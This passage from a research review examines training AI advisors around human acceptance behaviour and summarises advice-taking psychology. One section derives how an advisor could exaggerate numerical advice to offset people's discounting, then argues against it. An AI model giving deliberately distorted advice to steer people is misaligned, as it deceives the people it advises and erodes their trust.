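The published version used 50 splits of each dataset and reported expected and empirical utility separately. For the linear classifier on Scenario1, expected utility rose by 0.102, from 0.524 to 0.626. (The paper's text gives the final value as 0.606, but three of its tables give the gain as 0.102.) Expected utility also rose in most other settings, though not for the neural network on the German data. Empirical utility, which measures what the simulated team actually earned, often fell.

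Poor optimisation could have caused this, so the researchers also ran an exhaustive search, which needs no gradients. The search showed that poor optimisation was not the only cause. A short calculation shows that the objective is also a cause.

Suppose an advisor's recommendation is right with probability q on a certain kind of scan, and the advisor states a confidence of s, which is high enough for the radiologist to accept. With two possible answers and β = 1, the average expected utility works out as

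(2q − 1)(2s − 1)

while the team actually earns 2q − 1, whatever the value of s.

When q = 0.8, the objective gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the advisor honestly states 80%, and 0.6 if it states 100%. It therefore gives a higher value to the overconfident advisor, even though the radiologist accepts and the team earns 0.6 in both cases.

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes this problem in general terms. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Log loss is proper, but a score that is linear in the probability given to the true answer is not, because on a yes-or-no question the best report is always 0 or 1. Expected team utility is linear in this way wherever the person accepts.

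This largely explains why the neural network's expected utility on Moons rose far more than its empirical utility, although every prediction was already correct. Overconfidence did no harm there, but it can if the person's threshold differs from the one in training. Someone who would accept only advice at least 90% reliable would accept advice that is wrong one time in five, because the advisor states 100% confidence.

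The same feature can make the objective score good advice below no usable advice. If a perfectly accurate radiologist solves the case, the utility is 0.5. Accepting honest advice that is right 80% of the time gives the team an average utility of 0.6, but the objective calculates its expected utility as 0.36. Honest advice has to be right at least 85% of the time before the calculated value reaches 0.5, although accepting it is already worthwhile at 75%. The logarithm in the 2020 version doesn't fix this, because honest advice then has to be right about 92% of the time to score better than none.

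### The advisor that learned to be unsure

On the FICO and recidivism data, the linear classifier's expected utility rose to exactly 0.500, which is what a person gets alone if they are always right and lose 0.5 for solving each case (1 − 0.5). Retraining had made the classifier's confidence low on every case, so the simulated person solved all of them. Expected utility improved, but the advisor gave no usable advice. Empirical utility was also 0.500, as it must be when the person solves every case.

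The calculation above shows why the objective pushed the classifier in this direction. The ordinary linear classifier was right on about 73% of the FICO cases and 68% of the recidivism cases. If it reported complete confidence in every case, the team would score 0.46 on FICO and 0.36 on recidivism, less than the person scores alone. If it reported its actual confidence, the objective would undervalue its advice. Ideally it would be certain where it is reliable and unsure elsewhere, but a linear classifier's confidence rises only gradually with distance from its decision boundary, so it can't separate the two groups sharply. The neural network is more flexible, but it also ended at 0.500 on both datasets, so poor optimisation may have contributed.

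The 2020 results suggest that the ordinary classifiers were useful. In those runs, the linear classifiers on FICO and recidivism stayed as ordinary training left them, and their teams achieved utilities of 0.58 and 0.53, more than the person achieves alone. These figures were probably computed from simulated decisions, because the neural network's result on Moons in the same experiments is close to the empirical utility in the published version. If so, training for expected utility lowered the team's utility by about 0.08 on FICO and 0.03 on recidivism compared with these classifiers.

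An advisor that is always unsure can be the right result of training if the alternative is worse than no advice. But a developer who looked only at expected utility would count the retrained FICO classifier as a success. Measuring the payoffs of simulated decisions and how often the person accepts would reveal the problem.

### Changing the person's accuracy and the cost of mistakes

The published version repeats the experiments with different values of a and β. When the person was right only 80% of the time, the linear classifiers for FICO and recidivism no longer ended up with low confidence on every case, and their accuracy improved on the cases where the person accepted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a less accurate person leaves more cases on which an advisor can help.

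The formula supports this. A person who is 80% accurate has an expected utility of only 0.1 when deciding alone, compared with 0.5 for a person who is always right. Honest advice then has to be right only about 66% of the time to have a higher expected utility than the less accurate person deciding alone, so training should be much less likely to produce an advisor that keeps quiet.

In the 2020 experiments, the mistake penalty β that produced the largest gain differed between datasets. When the penalty was very high, an ordinary advisor could leave the team with lower utility than the person alone, as the linear classifier did on FICO at β = 7, where the threshold is about 0.94, and the neural network did on MIMIC at β = 500, where it is 0.999. A perfectly calibrated advisor could not do this to a person who follows the threshold rule, because that person would accept only when accepting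 raised expected utility. These classifiers were probably overconfident in their most confident predictions. On recidivism, retraining for the team moved utility back towards that of the person alone as the penalty rose, and giving less advice is the right response in that situation.

The published tables hold the solving cost λ at 0.5 throughout. This is less of a gap than it seems, because the two costs matter only in relation to each other. If every payoff is divided by 1 + β, team utility becomes, apart from a constant,

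share of right decisions − λ/(1 + β) × share of cases the person solves

Raising β from 1 to 3 therefore has the same effect on which advisor is best as halving λ. But the paper takes β to be at least 1, so with λ at 0.5 the ratio never exceeds 0.25. The tables cover settings where effort matters less than in the main experiments, but no settings where it matters more. The ratio could be higher if, for example, a radiologist has a long queue and reading one scan delays all the others.

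### When training for this person can help

Suppose an advisor could state its true chance of being right on every case, given the information it has. A person who follows the threshold rule would then accept exactly when accepting pays more than solving. No other advisor with the same information could lead them to a better choice, so retraining the advisor for the team could not raise the team's actual earnings.

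Training for this kind of person can therefore help only when the classifier falls short of that ideal, for instance because it is linear but the true pattern is curved. The experiments fit this fairly well. On Scenario1, the linear classifier gained 0.165 in the 2020 results, and the neural network, which was already 98% accurate, gained 0.008.

Even with a limited classifier, a developer can use a proper loss that puts more weight on decisions near the threshold without rewarding overconfidence. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) compared such losses with log loss on two artificial problems, using linear models and a range of possible thresholds. When the model could represent the true pattern, log loss gave the best worst-case results. When it could not, a loss designed for the whole range of thresholds led to better decisions than log loss, but the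 tests did not establish a general advantage over the Brier score, a standard proper loss based on squared error. This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the argument that ordinary training is hard to beat when the model is good enough.

### Caveats and proposed extensions

Bansal and colleagues present their model as a first step and expect more realistic models of people to be harder to optimise for. Later researchers object mainly to the assumptions about the person. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin point out that people are often irrational and are not equally accurate on every case. Amin and colleagues call this line of work a promising proof of concept despite its strong assumptions.

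The published version also urges people who habitually accept automated output with little thought to be aware of how much they rely on the system and to take full accountability for the outcomes. The threshold rule assumes this kind of acceptance, since the simulated person never looks at a case once the stated confidence is high enough.

Extending the method to people who don't go by stated confidence would change it the most. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who often override Autopilot because of the road or the weather. A radiologist might similarly learn to ignore an advisor on patients with old scars, however confident it is. For such users, Bansal and colleagues propose a loss that is constant on the cases users would choose to solve themselves, based on their mental model, and equal to log loss everywhere else. They expect this loss to have a more complicated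 pattern of flat regions and local optima.

That may be too pessimistic for the simplest version. If the radiologist's rule depends only on the patient, the advisor can't move a case into or out of the flat region by changing its confidence. The loss then amounts to ordinary log loss on the cases where the radiologist accepts advice, which developers already know how to minimise. The difficulty returns if the radiologist's rule also depends on the advisor's output or shifts as they learn from the advisor's mistakes.

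## The person accepts when unsure of their own judgement

A radiologist may decide whether to take advice before considering how confident the advisor is. If they are sure the scan is clear, they sign the report, and if they hesitate, they follow the recommendation. Mahmood and colleagues based a training method on this rule. The person has some confidence, C, in their initial judgement, and a threshold, τ. They keep their judgement if C is above τ and accept the advice otherwise.

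This rule does not depend on the advisor's confidence, so it belongs to the simpler kind mentioned at the end of the previous section, and ordinary training methods work for it.

### From a threshold to a training weight

If the developer knew τ, they could train the advisor only on cases where C ≤ τ and weight those cases equally. The person ignores advice in all other cases, so the advisor's errors there do no harm.

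In practice τ is unknown and varies between people and from one decision to the next. Suppose each decision has a new threshold drawn from a known distribution, and let F(C) be the probability that the threshold is below C. The person then keeps their initial judgement with probability F(C) and accepts the advice with probability 1 − F(C). The advisor can't change these probabilities, so the weighting method described earlier still works if we weight each case by 1 − F(C) instead of p. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the weight is 1 − C.

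Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure of one scan and 60% sure of another. The weights are 0.05 and 0.40, so an error on the second scan counts eight times as much. On a yes-or-no question, confidence runs only from 0.5 to 1, and spreading the thresholds evenly over that range doubles both weights but keeps their ratio at eight. If the thresholds all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, however, the weights are 0 and 1, and the advisor learns nothing from scans like the first.

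The weight depends on how sure people feel, whether or not they are right. Scans that a radiologist confidently misreads get the same small weight as scans they confidently read correctly because, under the rule, the radiologist would reject the correction anyway. As a result, the advisor may be weakest on people's most confident mistakes.

### Simulated admissions officers

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the weights on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. Test scores were more informative for a privileged majority, while grades were more informative for everyone else. Simulated admissions officers judged 90% of the privileged applicants correctly and 60% of the others.

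Weights based on the true distribution of thresholds improved team accuracy the most. Weights based on a wrong distribution usually helped too, except when the true thresholds were mostly very high or very low. The simple weight of 1 − C was a reasonable default in many cases.

The method helped most when an ordinary advisor judged the same applicants well as the officers did. Weighting changed little when the officers judged well the applicants that the ordinary advisor judged poorly, because the two already complemented each other.

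The researchers also made some simulated officers underconfident about applicants they judged well and overconfident about those they judged badly. As expected, weighting by confidence then produced better teams than weighting by actual accuracy, because the officers accepted advice according to how sure they felt.

### A test with people

The next test used the same pictures of objects and dogs as the experiment by Amin and colleagues described earlier. To set the weights, Mahmood and colleagues needed people's confidence on 9,446 training pictures. They had 206 online workers label 500 of them, with about nine labels per picture. The workers did not report how sure they felt, and the researchers used the share who gave the most common answer as a stand-in for confidence. A neural network then predicted this share for the remaining pictures.

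They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a weight of 1 − confidence. Like Amin and colleagues, they stopped training early, at a target of 65% accuracy, close to the workers' own. Another 130 workers then labelled 18 pictures each with help from one of the two networks.

| Pictures | People alone | Ordinary advisor alone | Weighted advisor alone | Team, ordinary advisor | Team, weighted advisor |
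|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| Higher predicted confidence | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Lower predicted confidence | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted advisor was less accurate by itself, but its team was seven points more accurate, a statistically significant difference. With the ordinary advisor, the team did worse than the advisor alone. (The figures for people alone come from the earlier labelling, with different workers and pictures.)

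The result for dogs fits the threshold rule, but the result for objects is harder to explain. The weighted advisor was 23 points less accurate on objects, yet its team was four points more accurate. (This difference is insignificant according to the paper's text but highly significant according to its table.) Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object pictures are hard and that the weighted advisor helped with those. However, the team also gained four points on the pictures with higher predicted confidence, where the weighted advisor was again much less accurate. If people ignore advice when they are sure, the two teams should do equally well on such pictures. People may have found it easy to dismiss obvious errors, or the two groups of workers may have differed.

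The experiment measured final accuracy and did not report how often people accepted advice, so it is better evidence for the weighted advisor than for the threshold rule. In further simulations, the weighted advisor's team did better at every accuracy level the researchers tried, but the size of its lead depended on how early they stopped training.

### Trust that depends on agreement

Under the threshold rule, an unsure person always accepts. Amin and colleagues instead make the probability of acceptance depend on how often the advisor contradicts the person when the person is sure. If the advisor contradicts a radiologist on a share D of the scans the radiologist is sure about, the radiologist accepts its advice on the other scans with probability 1 − D.

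*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) provides the main evidence for this assumption. In the study, 301 people predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They were more willing to switch to an advisor's answer on cases they were unsure about if the advisor had earlier agreed with them on cases they felt sure about, even though all the advisors were equally accurate. In a second experiment, people learned the advisor's overall accuracy along the way, and earlier agreement no longer had this effect. The assumption therefore suits people who get little information about how good their advisor is.

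Let A be the advisor's error rate on the cases where the person is unsure, and H the person's own error rate on them. On those cases,

team error = (1 − D) × A + D × H = A + D × (H − A)

The team makes exactly the person's errors when the person is sure. The developer therefore wants an advisor that corrects people when they are unsure (a low A) and agrees with them when they are sure (a low D). Amin and colleagues call these aims complementarity and alignment.

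An advisor that is more accurate on the scans a radiologist is unsure about can still increase the team's error on them if it contradicts the radiologist more often on the sure ones. Suppose the radiologist misreads 40% of the unsure scans, and rejects advice on them at the same rate that the advisor contradicts the sure readings. An advisor that errs on 25% of the unsure scans and contradicts 5% of the sure readings gives a team error of 25.75% on the unsure scans. An advisor that errs on only 15% but contradicts half of the sure readings gives a team error of 27.5%, because the radiologist rejects half of its better advice.

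This reversal requires a lot of disagreement. If the more accurate advisor contradicted the radiologist on 20% of the sure scans instead of half, its team error would be 20%. Lowering A by one percentage point would then reduce team error by 0.8 points, while lowering D by one point would reduce it by only 0.25. Lowering D would help more than lowering A only if D were above 75%. The benefit of lowering D does grow as the advisor improves, because each rejected recommendation then loses more accuracy.

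### What the theorems establish

An advisor can disagree with a confident person because it is wrong or because the person is. Let α be the person's accuracy on the cases they are sure about, and E the advisor's error rate on those cases. With two possible answers, and errors that are independent once the true answer is given,

D = α × E + (1 − α) × (1 − E)

If the radiologist is right about 95% of the scans they are sure of, an advisor that never errs contradicts them on 5% of those scans. Its team error on the unsure scans is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The conflict almost disappears when the advisor is highly accurate and the person is usually right when sure. It is more serious when the advisor is limited or when people are often sure and wrong.

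Amin and colleagues' main theorem about the conflict between agreement and correction covers models such as logistic regression, whose losses are smooth and bowl-shaped. One setting of the parameters gives the best agreement and another gives the best correction. The theorem puts a lower bound on how much correction worsens for each unit of agreement gained. If lowering one loss raises the other, this rate grows without limit as the model approaches the setting with the best agreement.

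The same is true of many pairs of smooth losses with different lowest points. Near the lowest point of one loss, each further step toward it brings almost no improvement, while the other loss keeps rising at a steady rate. An advisor tuned purely for correction can therefore gain a little agreement while giving up almost no correction.

The researchers conclude that one model is not enough to both agree with people on the cases they are sure about and correct them on the rest. This holds for a type of model whose best settings for the two aims differ. But because the aims concern different cases, a sufficiently flexible network could achieve both.

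Another theorem gives the lower bound, mentioned earlier, on what a developer gains by using two models instead of one. The guaranteed gain is larger when people are more accurate in the cases they are sure about, and when sure and unsure cases are about equally common. Simulations with invented college applicants showed the same pattern. The theorem assumes that both losses curve upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere, and that every case goes to the right model. It also adds the two losses, but the team error multiplies them, so the bound is only a guide for real teams.

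According to the paper's main text, if some cases go to the wrong model, the guaranteed gain shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty about where cases belong. According to the appendix, this also requires the loss from sending cases to the wrong model to be smaller than the gain from perfect routing. Otherwise, the guaranteed gain can be negative.

### Two specialists and a routing rule

Amin and colleagues therefore train two specialists. The aligned specialist learns to reproduce people's judgements, weighting each case by F(C), so it concentrates on cases where people are sure. The complementary specialist learns the true answers, weighting each case by 1 − F(C). Ideally, the system would show the aligned specialist's advice when the person is sure and the complementary specialist's advice when they are not.

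The system can't observe how sure the person is, so it shows the advice of whichever specialist is more confident. The aligned specialist's confidence is its estimated chance of matching the person, while the complementary specialist's is its estimated chance of being right. Each is meant to be most confident on the cases it trained for.

The researchers prove that team accuracy under this rule is at most ε below that of ideal routing, under two main conditions. On every case where the person is sure, the aligned specialist must be at least as confident as the complementary one. On cases where the person is unsure and the aligned specialist is the more confident of the two, its chance of being right must be at most ε lower than the complementary specialist's. The condition on sure cases comes close to assuming that the rule works there. The theorem also requires both specialists to be well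 calibrated, but the proof never uses that requirement.

In this model, the aligned specialist's advice never changes a decision for the better. When the system shows this advice to someone who is sure, they keep their own judgement, and the only effect of advice that agrees with them is to make them more willing to accept advice later. If a radiologist is sure and wrong, the aligned specialist will tend to give the same wrong answer.

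People who are confident in their own judgement sometimes accept advice that contradicts it, so an advisor that agrees with their mistakes gives up some chances to correct them. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) had 121 people predict share price movements from short summaries of company calls. Participants accepted contradicting advice 23% of the time when their confidence was above the median, and 42% of the time when it was below.

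### The image test

The image experiment by Amin and colleagues compared all these advisors using simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time without help.

| Advisor | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single network trained for the team (behaviour-aware) | 65.0% | 70.9% |
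| Two specialists, ideal routing | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two specialists, routed by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The best team used the ensemble of the two specialists and came out six points ahead of standard AI. But the ensemble was right on 82.6% of pictures by itself, so the person's involvement lowered accuracy by more than seven points. The behaviour-aware network is a better example of a person and an AI each adding something, since the two together did better than either alone.

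The comparison also favours the ensemble because stopping the training early held back the single networks much more than the ensemble. A specialist that is right on 83% of one half of the pictures and 40% of the other half is 61.5% accurate overall. Two such specialists with opposite strengths would reach 83% if the system always picked the right one. The table has no single network about as accurate as the ensemble, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from suiting the advice to people's confidence and how much from the advice being better.

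The simulated people also accepted advice according to the model used in training, with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. The test therefore shows what the method can achieve if that model is correct.

Mahmood and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check against real behaviour. On dogs, people were right 46% of the time alone and 55% with the ordinary advisor, which was right 61% of the time. They closed 9 points of the 15-point gap between them and the advisor. With the weighted advisor, they closed 18 points of a 25-point gap, a larger share.

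Under the trust assumption, people should have accepted less of the weighted advisor's advice on dogs. That advisor was wrong about 37% of the objects, compared with 14% for the ordinary one, so it must have contradicted people much more often on pictures they were sure about. This is only a rough check, because the figure for people alone comes from other workers and pictures, and people may have been good at spotting which advice was right. Still, over 18 pictures there is no sign that disagreement about objects made people reject advice about dogs.

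### Can a developer know how sure people are?

All these methods need an estimate of people's confidence on each training case. Takayanagi and colleagues used personal traits and the text of the summary to try to predict whether a person's confidence would be above or below the median. Their best model was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A prediction that is right 67% of the time is of some use, but it makes the difference between the weights much smaller. If the developer knew exactly who was unsure, they could give those cases 1.8 times the weight of the others, matching the acceptance rates of 42% and 23%. With 67% accuracy, and if acceptance depends only on actual confidence, the rates for predicted low and high confidence are about 36% and 30%, a ratio of only 1.2. In the earlier example with two kinds of scan, the less accurate advisor was the better choice only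 when the ratio was above 1.5.

Acceptance also depends on more than confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues randomly told participants that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate. Among confident people, acceptance was 16% with the lower figure and 30% with the higher one. Among unsure people, it was 40% and 45%, not a significant difference. A rule based only on confidence leaves out this effect, which was strongest among confident people, who the rule predicts will never accept.

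A developer could instead estimate how likely the person is to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Should I Trust* that people's confidence is a poor guide to this. They fitted simple decision rules to each person's past answers, let the person edit the rules, and then checked how well the rules did on similar cases with known answers. In an experiment with 293 participants, using these estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. The estimates can help people decide when to listen to the AI, but how sure people feel may matter more for predicting when they will, as it did by design for the simulated admissions officers.

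Takayanagi and colleagues also propose changing people's confidence depending on whether the advice is right. They report a potential improvement in team performance of nearly 50%, but this is a relative change in acceptance rates. If confident people behaved like unsure ones when the advice was right, they would accept it 41% of the time instead of 28%. If unsure people behaved like confident ones when it was wrong, they would accept it 21% of the time instead of 43%. Achieving these rates would require perfect control over people's confidence. The system would also have to detect when its advice was wrong, in which case it could give different advice. The only possible way to influence confidence that the researchers examined was the emotional tone of the text, which correlated weakly with confidence (0.22).

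Advisors may shift people's confidence without anyone intending it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, and 40 alone again. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed, although their accuracy did not change. Telling people straight away whether they were right weakened the effect. Every participant used the AI in the middle stage, so some of the drift could have other causes. However, some participants' confidence fell towards the AI's, while others' rose towards it.

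Li and colleagues found that more confident participants were slightly more accurate before using the AI (a correlation of 0.17), but they found no significant link between confidence and accuracy during or after its use. If a developer sets the weights from confidence measured before deployment, the weights may therefore be out of date once people start using the advisor. The derivation of the weights also assumes that the advisor can't affect how often people keep their initial judgement. If an advisor that sounds confident makes its users more confident in themselves, they will reject more of its advice, and training would have to account for that.

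## What advice-taking experiments say the model should contain

The previous two sections used rules under which people accept advice when the advisor is confident or when they are unsure themselves. Those rules began as assumptions. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how people use advice, mostly with human advisors and questions that have numerical answers. Their experiments suggest what an acceptance model should contain and show how an average can mislead a developer who trains a model on it.

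### The weight of advice

In a typical judge–advisor experiment, a participant makes an initial estimate, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In Yaniv's sample question, the student has answered 1905 and the advisor 1830. The weight of advice, w, is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

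w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the student's final answer is 1885, w is −20/−75, or about 0.27. It is 0 if the student keeps 1905 and 1 if the student switches to 1830. On a yes-or-no question, w is either 0 or 1 when the advice contradicts the person, so its average over those cases is the acceptance probability p.

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A student who answers 1905, sees 1904 and changes to 1900 has a w of 5. People can also move away from the advice, which makes w negative. Values outside the range 0 to 1 were rare in Yaniv's first experiment, where more than 95% of final estimates lay between the initial estimate and the advice. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but this can bias the average. If one person moves 20% of the way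 towards the advice and another moves equally far in the opposite direction, the average w is 0 before the replacement and 0.1 after it.

The weight w also doesn't measure confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that when a good advisor largely agrees with someone, the advice barely changes that person's best guess, but it may change how sure they are. A radiologist who becomes more certain after the advisor agrees has used the advice, and may be harder to correct later.

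### Egocentric discounting

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight, relative to advice, than its accuracy warrants. In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students answered 15 questions and then saw, for each question, an estimate drawn at random from 50 earlier students' estimates. They earned a bonus for accurate final answers. The average weight they gave the advice (w) was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

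If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best w is 0.5. The advisors here were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56. Yaniv also reports that participants in Harvey and Fischer (1997) moved 20–30% of the way to the advice, and that participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) discounted both good and poor advice, though they could tell the two apart.

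Across 129 samples with about 17,300 participants, the average w is higher, at 0.39. It is 0.48 when people believe the advice is high quality, about 0.37 when they have no information about its quality, and 0.32 when they believe it is low quality. The overall average may be too high, because studies that found low values seem to be missing from the published record.

Discounting did little harm in Yaniv's experiment. The advice cut the students' average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every w would have improved accuracy by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. But an AI advisor may be much more accurate than the person it advises, and discounting then does more harm. Suppose the person's and the advisor's errors are independent and average zero, and the person's typical error (the standard deviation) is 10.

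| Advisor's typical error | Best w | Final error if w is 0.27 | Final error at the best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

If people keep w at 0.27, making the advisor five times as accurate barely improves their final answers. But they can do better without finding the exact best weight. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) shows that imperfect weighting beats both simple averaging and choosing one of the two estimates over a sizeable range of differences in ability.

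### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the evidence behind their own estimate but see only the advisor's number. People who know more have more evidence to recall, so this explanation fits the finding that the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half.

Yaniv considers two motivational explanations less convincing. Inflated self-opinion alone would not clearly explain why w depends on how much people know and how good the advice is. Commitment to an earlier answer should have been weak, because the students answered in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify their answers.

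People seem to use advice less when they have an opinion of their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* found that people who suspended their own judgement used others' estimates of calories less egocentrically and more accurately. In the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists followed the AI less when they had to record a diagnosis before seeing its advice.

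These results don't settle whether people underuse advice because they can't see the advisor's reasons or because they have already formed an opinion, since someone who hasn't formed an estimate also has no supporting evidence in mind. The advisor should explain itself if the first is the problem and speak earlier if it's the second, although people may then also accept more of its mistakes. The evidence on explanations is discouraging. *Beyond AI advice* examined 16 experimental conditions in which people saw explanations or extra information about the AI, and found no consistent increase in how much advice people took or how well they told right advice from wrong.

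### Advice that is close to or far from the person's opinion

The weight of advice also depends on how far the advice is from the initial estimate. In Yaniv's second experiment, 48 students each received near, intermediate and far advice, which a computer selected from 120 real estimates for each question. The last two rows of this table are approximate because they multiply the average distance by the average w.

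| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
| w, more knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| w, less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Approximate move, more knowledgeable half | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Approximate move, less knowledgeable half | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

The more knowledgeable students gave distant advice less weight, perhaps because they had more reason than the others to assume that an estimate so far from theirs was wrong. In a third experiment, where the computer created the advice by adding or subtracting up to 75 years, the weight w fell with distance in both groups.

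Three categories of distance can't show the full shape of the curve. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) ran six experiments, most of which varied the distance between advice and initial estimate in small steps. Participants estimated distances between capital cities, calories in food, or historical dates. They gave little weight to very near advice. The weight rose steeply as advice got further away, then declined slowly. In two of the experiments, people ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time, presumably because it seemed almost the same as their own answer. Near advice did make participants more confident, though.

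The absolute move kept growing with distance, even when the advice differed from the initial estimate by 150%. The growth was roughly linear in most experiments but slowed in the last one, which had 98 participants. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also found a curved pattern for w and a steady increase in the absolute move. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* found that when several advisors give estimates, people greatly discount the ones furthest from their own.

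An acceptance model for numerical advice, such as the size of a tumour or the probability of a relapse, should therefore let w vary with distance. It should also allow for more knowledgeable people being less willing to make large changes.

### What an average weight of 0.3 can mean

An average w of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or that 30% of people switch to it completely and the rest ignore it, and these two populations need different advisors.

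Let a be the advice and m the best estimate of the truth, given everything the system knows, including the person's initial estimate h. Suppose the loss is the squared error of the final answer. Leaving out the uncertainty about the truth, which advice can't change, the expected loss is

- (h + w(a − h) − m)², if everyone moves by the same share w
- (1 − p)(h − m)² + p(a − m)², if a share p switches and the rest stay.

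The first loss is zero when the final answer equals m, so the best advice is

a = h + (m − h)/w

The second loss is lowest when a = m, whatever the value of p. An advisor should therefore give its best estimate to people who switch completely, but exaggerate to people who move part of the way.

Suppose h is 100, m is 130 and the average w is 0.3. People who move part of the way toward the advice end up at 109 if the advice is an honest 130, and at exactly 130 if the advice is 200.

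| Advice | Loss if everyone moves 30% of the way | Loss if 30% of people switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 900 |
| 130 | 441 | 630 |
| 200 | 0 | 2,100 |

If 30% of people switch, the exaggerated advice is much worse than no advice. The average final answer is still 130, so a developer who checked only that average would think the advisor was working perfectly.

Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that the distribution of w, the weight a person gives to advice, tends to have three peaks, at 0 (ignoring the advice), at 1 (adopting it fully) and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) build on this in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. In their model, people first decide whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then judge how far to move. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, also fitted a two-stage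 model after finding that people changed their answers in only 35% to 56% of cases, depending on the task.

Across more than 100,000 judgements from 49 experiments, people most often compromised between their own judgement and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The shares varied greatly between experiments, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

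The two loss formulas combine into one that covers any such mixture. If w varies between people or occasions but does not depend on the advice or the truth, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

a = h + (m − h) × (average of w) / (average of w²)

The last factor is 1/w when everyone has the same w, and 1 when w is always 0 or 1, because then w² equals w. A developer who wants to adjust numerical advice therefore needs to know both the average of w and how much it varies.

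In Yaniv's first experiment, w was between 0 and 0.3 in 58% of trials, between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20%, and at least 0.7 in 22%. Taking 0, 0.5 and 0.85 as typical values for these groups gives an average w of 0.29, close to the actual 0.27, and a factor of roughly 1.4. The best advice in the example would then be about 141 instead of 200.

### Why exaggerating is a poor recipe

Even this smaller exaggeration assumes that people give distant advice the same weight as near advice. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students moved their estimates about 14 years when the advice was 50 years away and only 16 when it was 94 years away. Exaggeration would have gained little with these students, and no advice in the tested range would have moved them 30 years on average. Exaggeration would have worked best on the students who knew least. Schultze and colleagues' results are more favourable to exaggeration, because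 the absolute size of the shift kept increasing with distance.

However, participants in those experiments did not learn the right answers along the way, so they had little chance to catch an advisor exaggerating. In practice, people often learn the answer later. If the advisor said 200 and the answer turns out to be 130, they have good reason to trust it less. If w then fell from 0.3 to 0.2, advice of 200 would move them only to 120, and the formula would give 250 as the advice needed to reach 130. Each increase would make the advisor look less reliable and could lower w again.

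The recipe also requires the developer to know h and w accurately. If the developer assumes that h is 100 but it is actually 120, advice of 200 takes the person to 144, while honest advice would take them to 123. If h is 100 but w is actually 0.6, advice of 200 takes them to 160, while honest advice would take them to 118. In both cases honest advice leaves them closer to 130. An advisor that speaks before the person has given an initial estimate has to guess both h and w.

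A safer way to use these findings is to keep the advice honest and try to raise w when the advisor is reliable, for example by telling people how accurate it has been.

### Do people discount algorithms more?

Much of this evidence concerns human advisors, and people may treat an AI differently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, including mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm.

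The experiments differed in ways that may explain the conflict. In the 2015 experiments, participants chose between a human and an algorithm for a series of forecasts, often after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2019 experiments, they mostly revised estimates without seeing how well the algorithm had performed. People may trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see mistakes. If so, a developer who relies on data from first-time users will overestimate how often experienced users accept recommendations.

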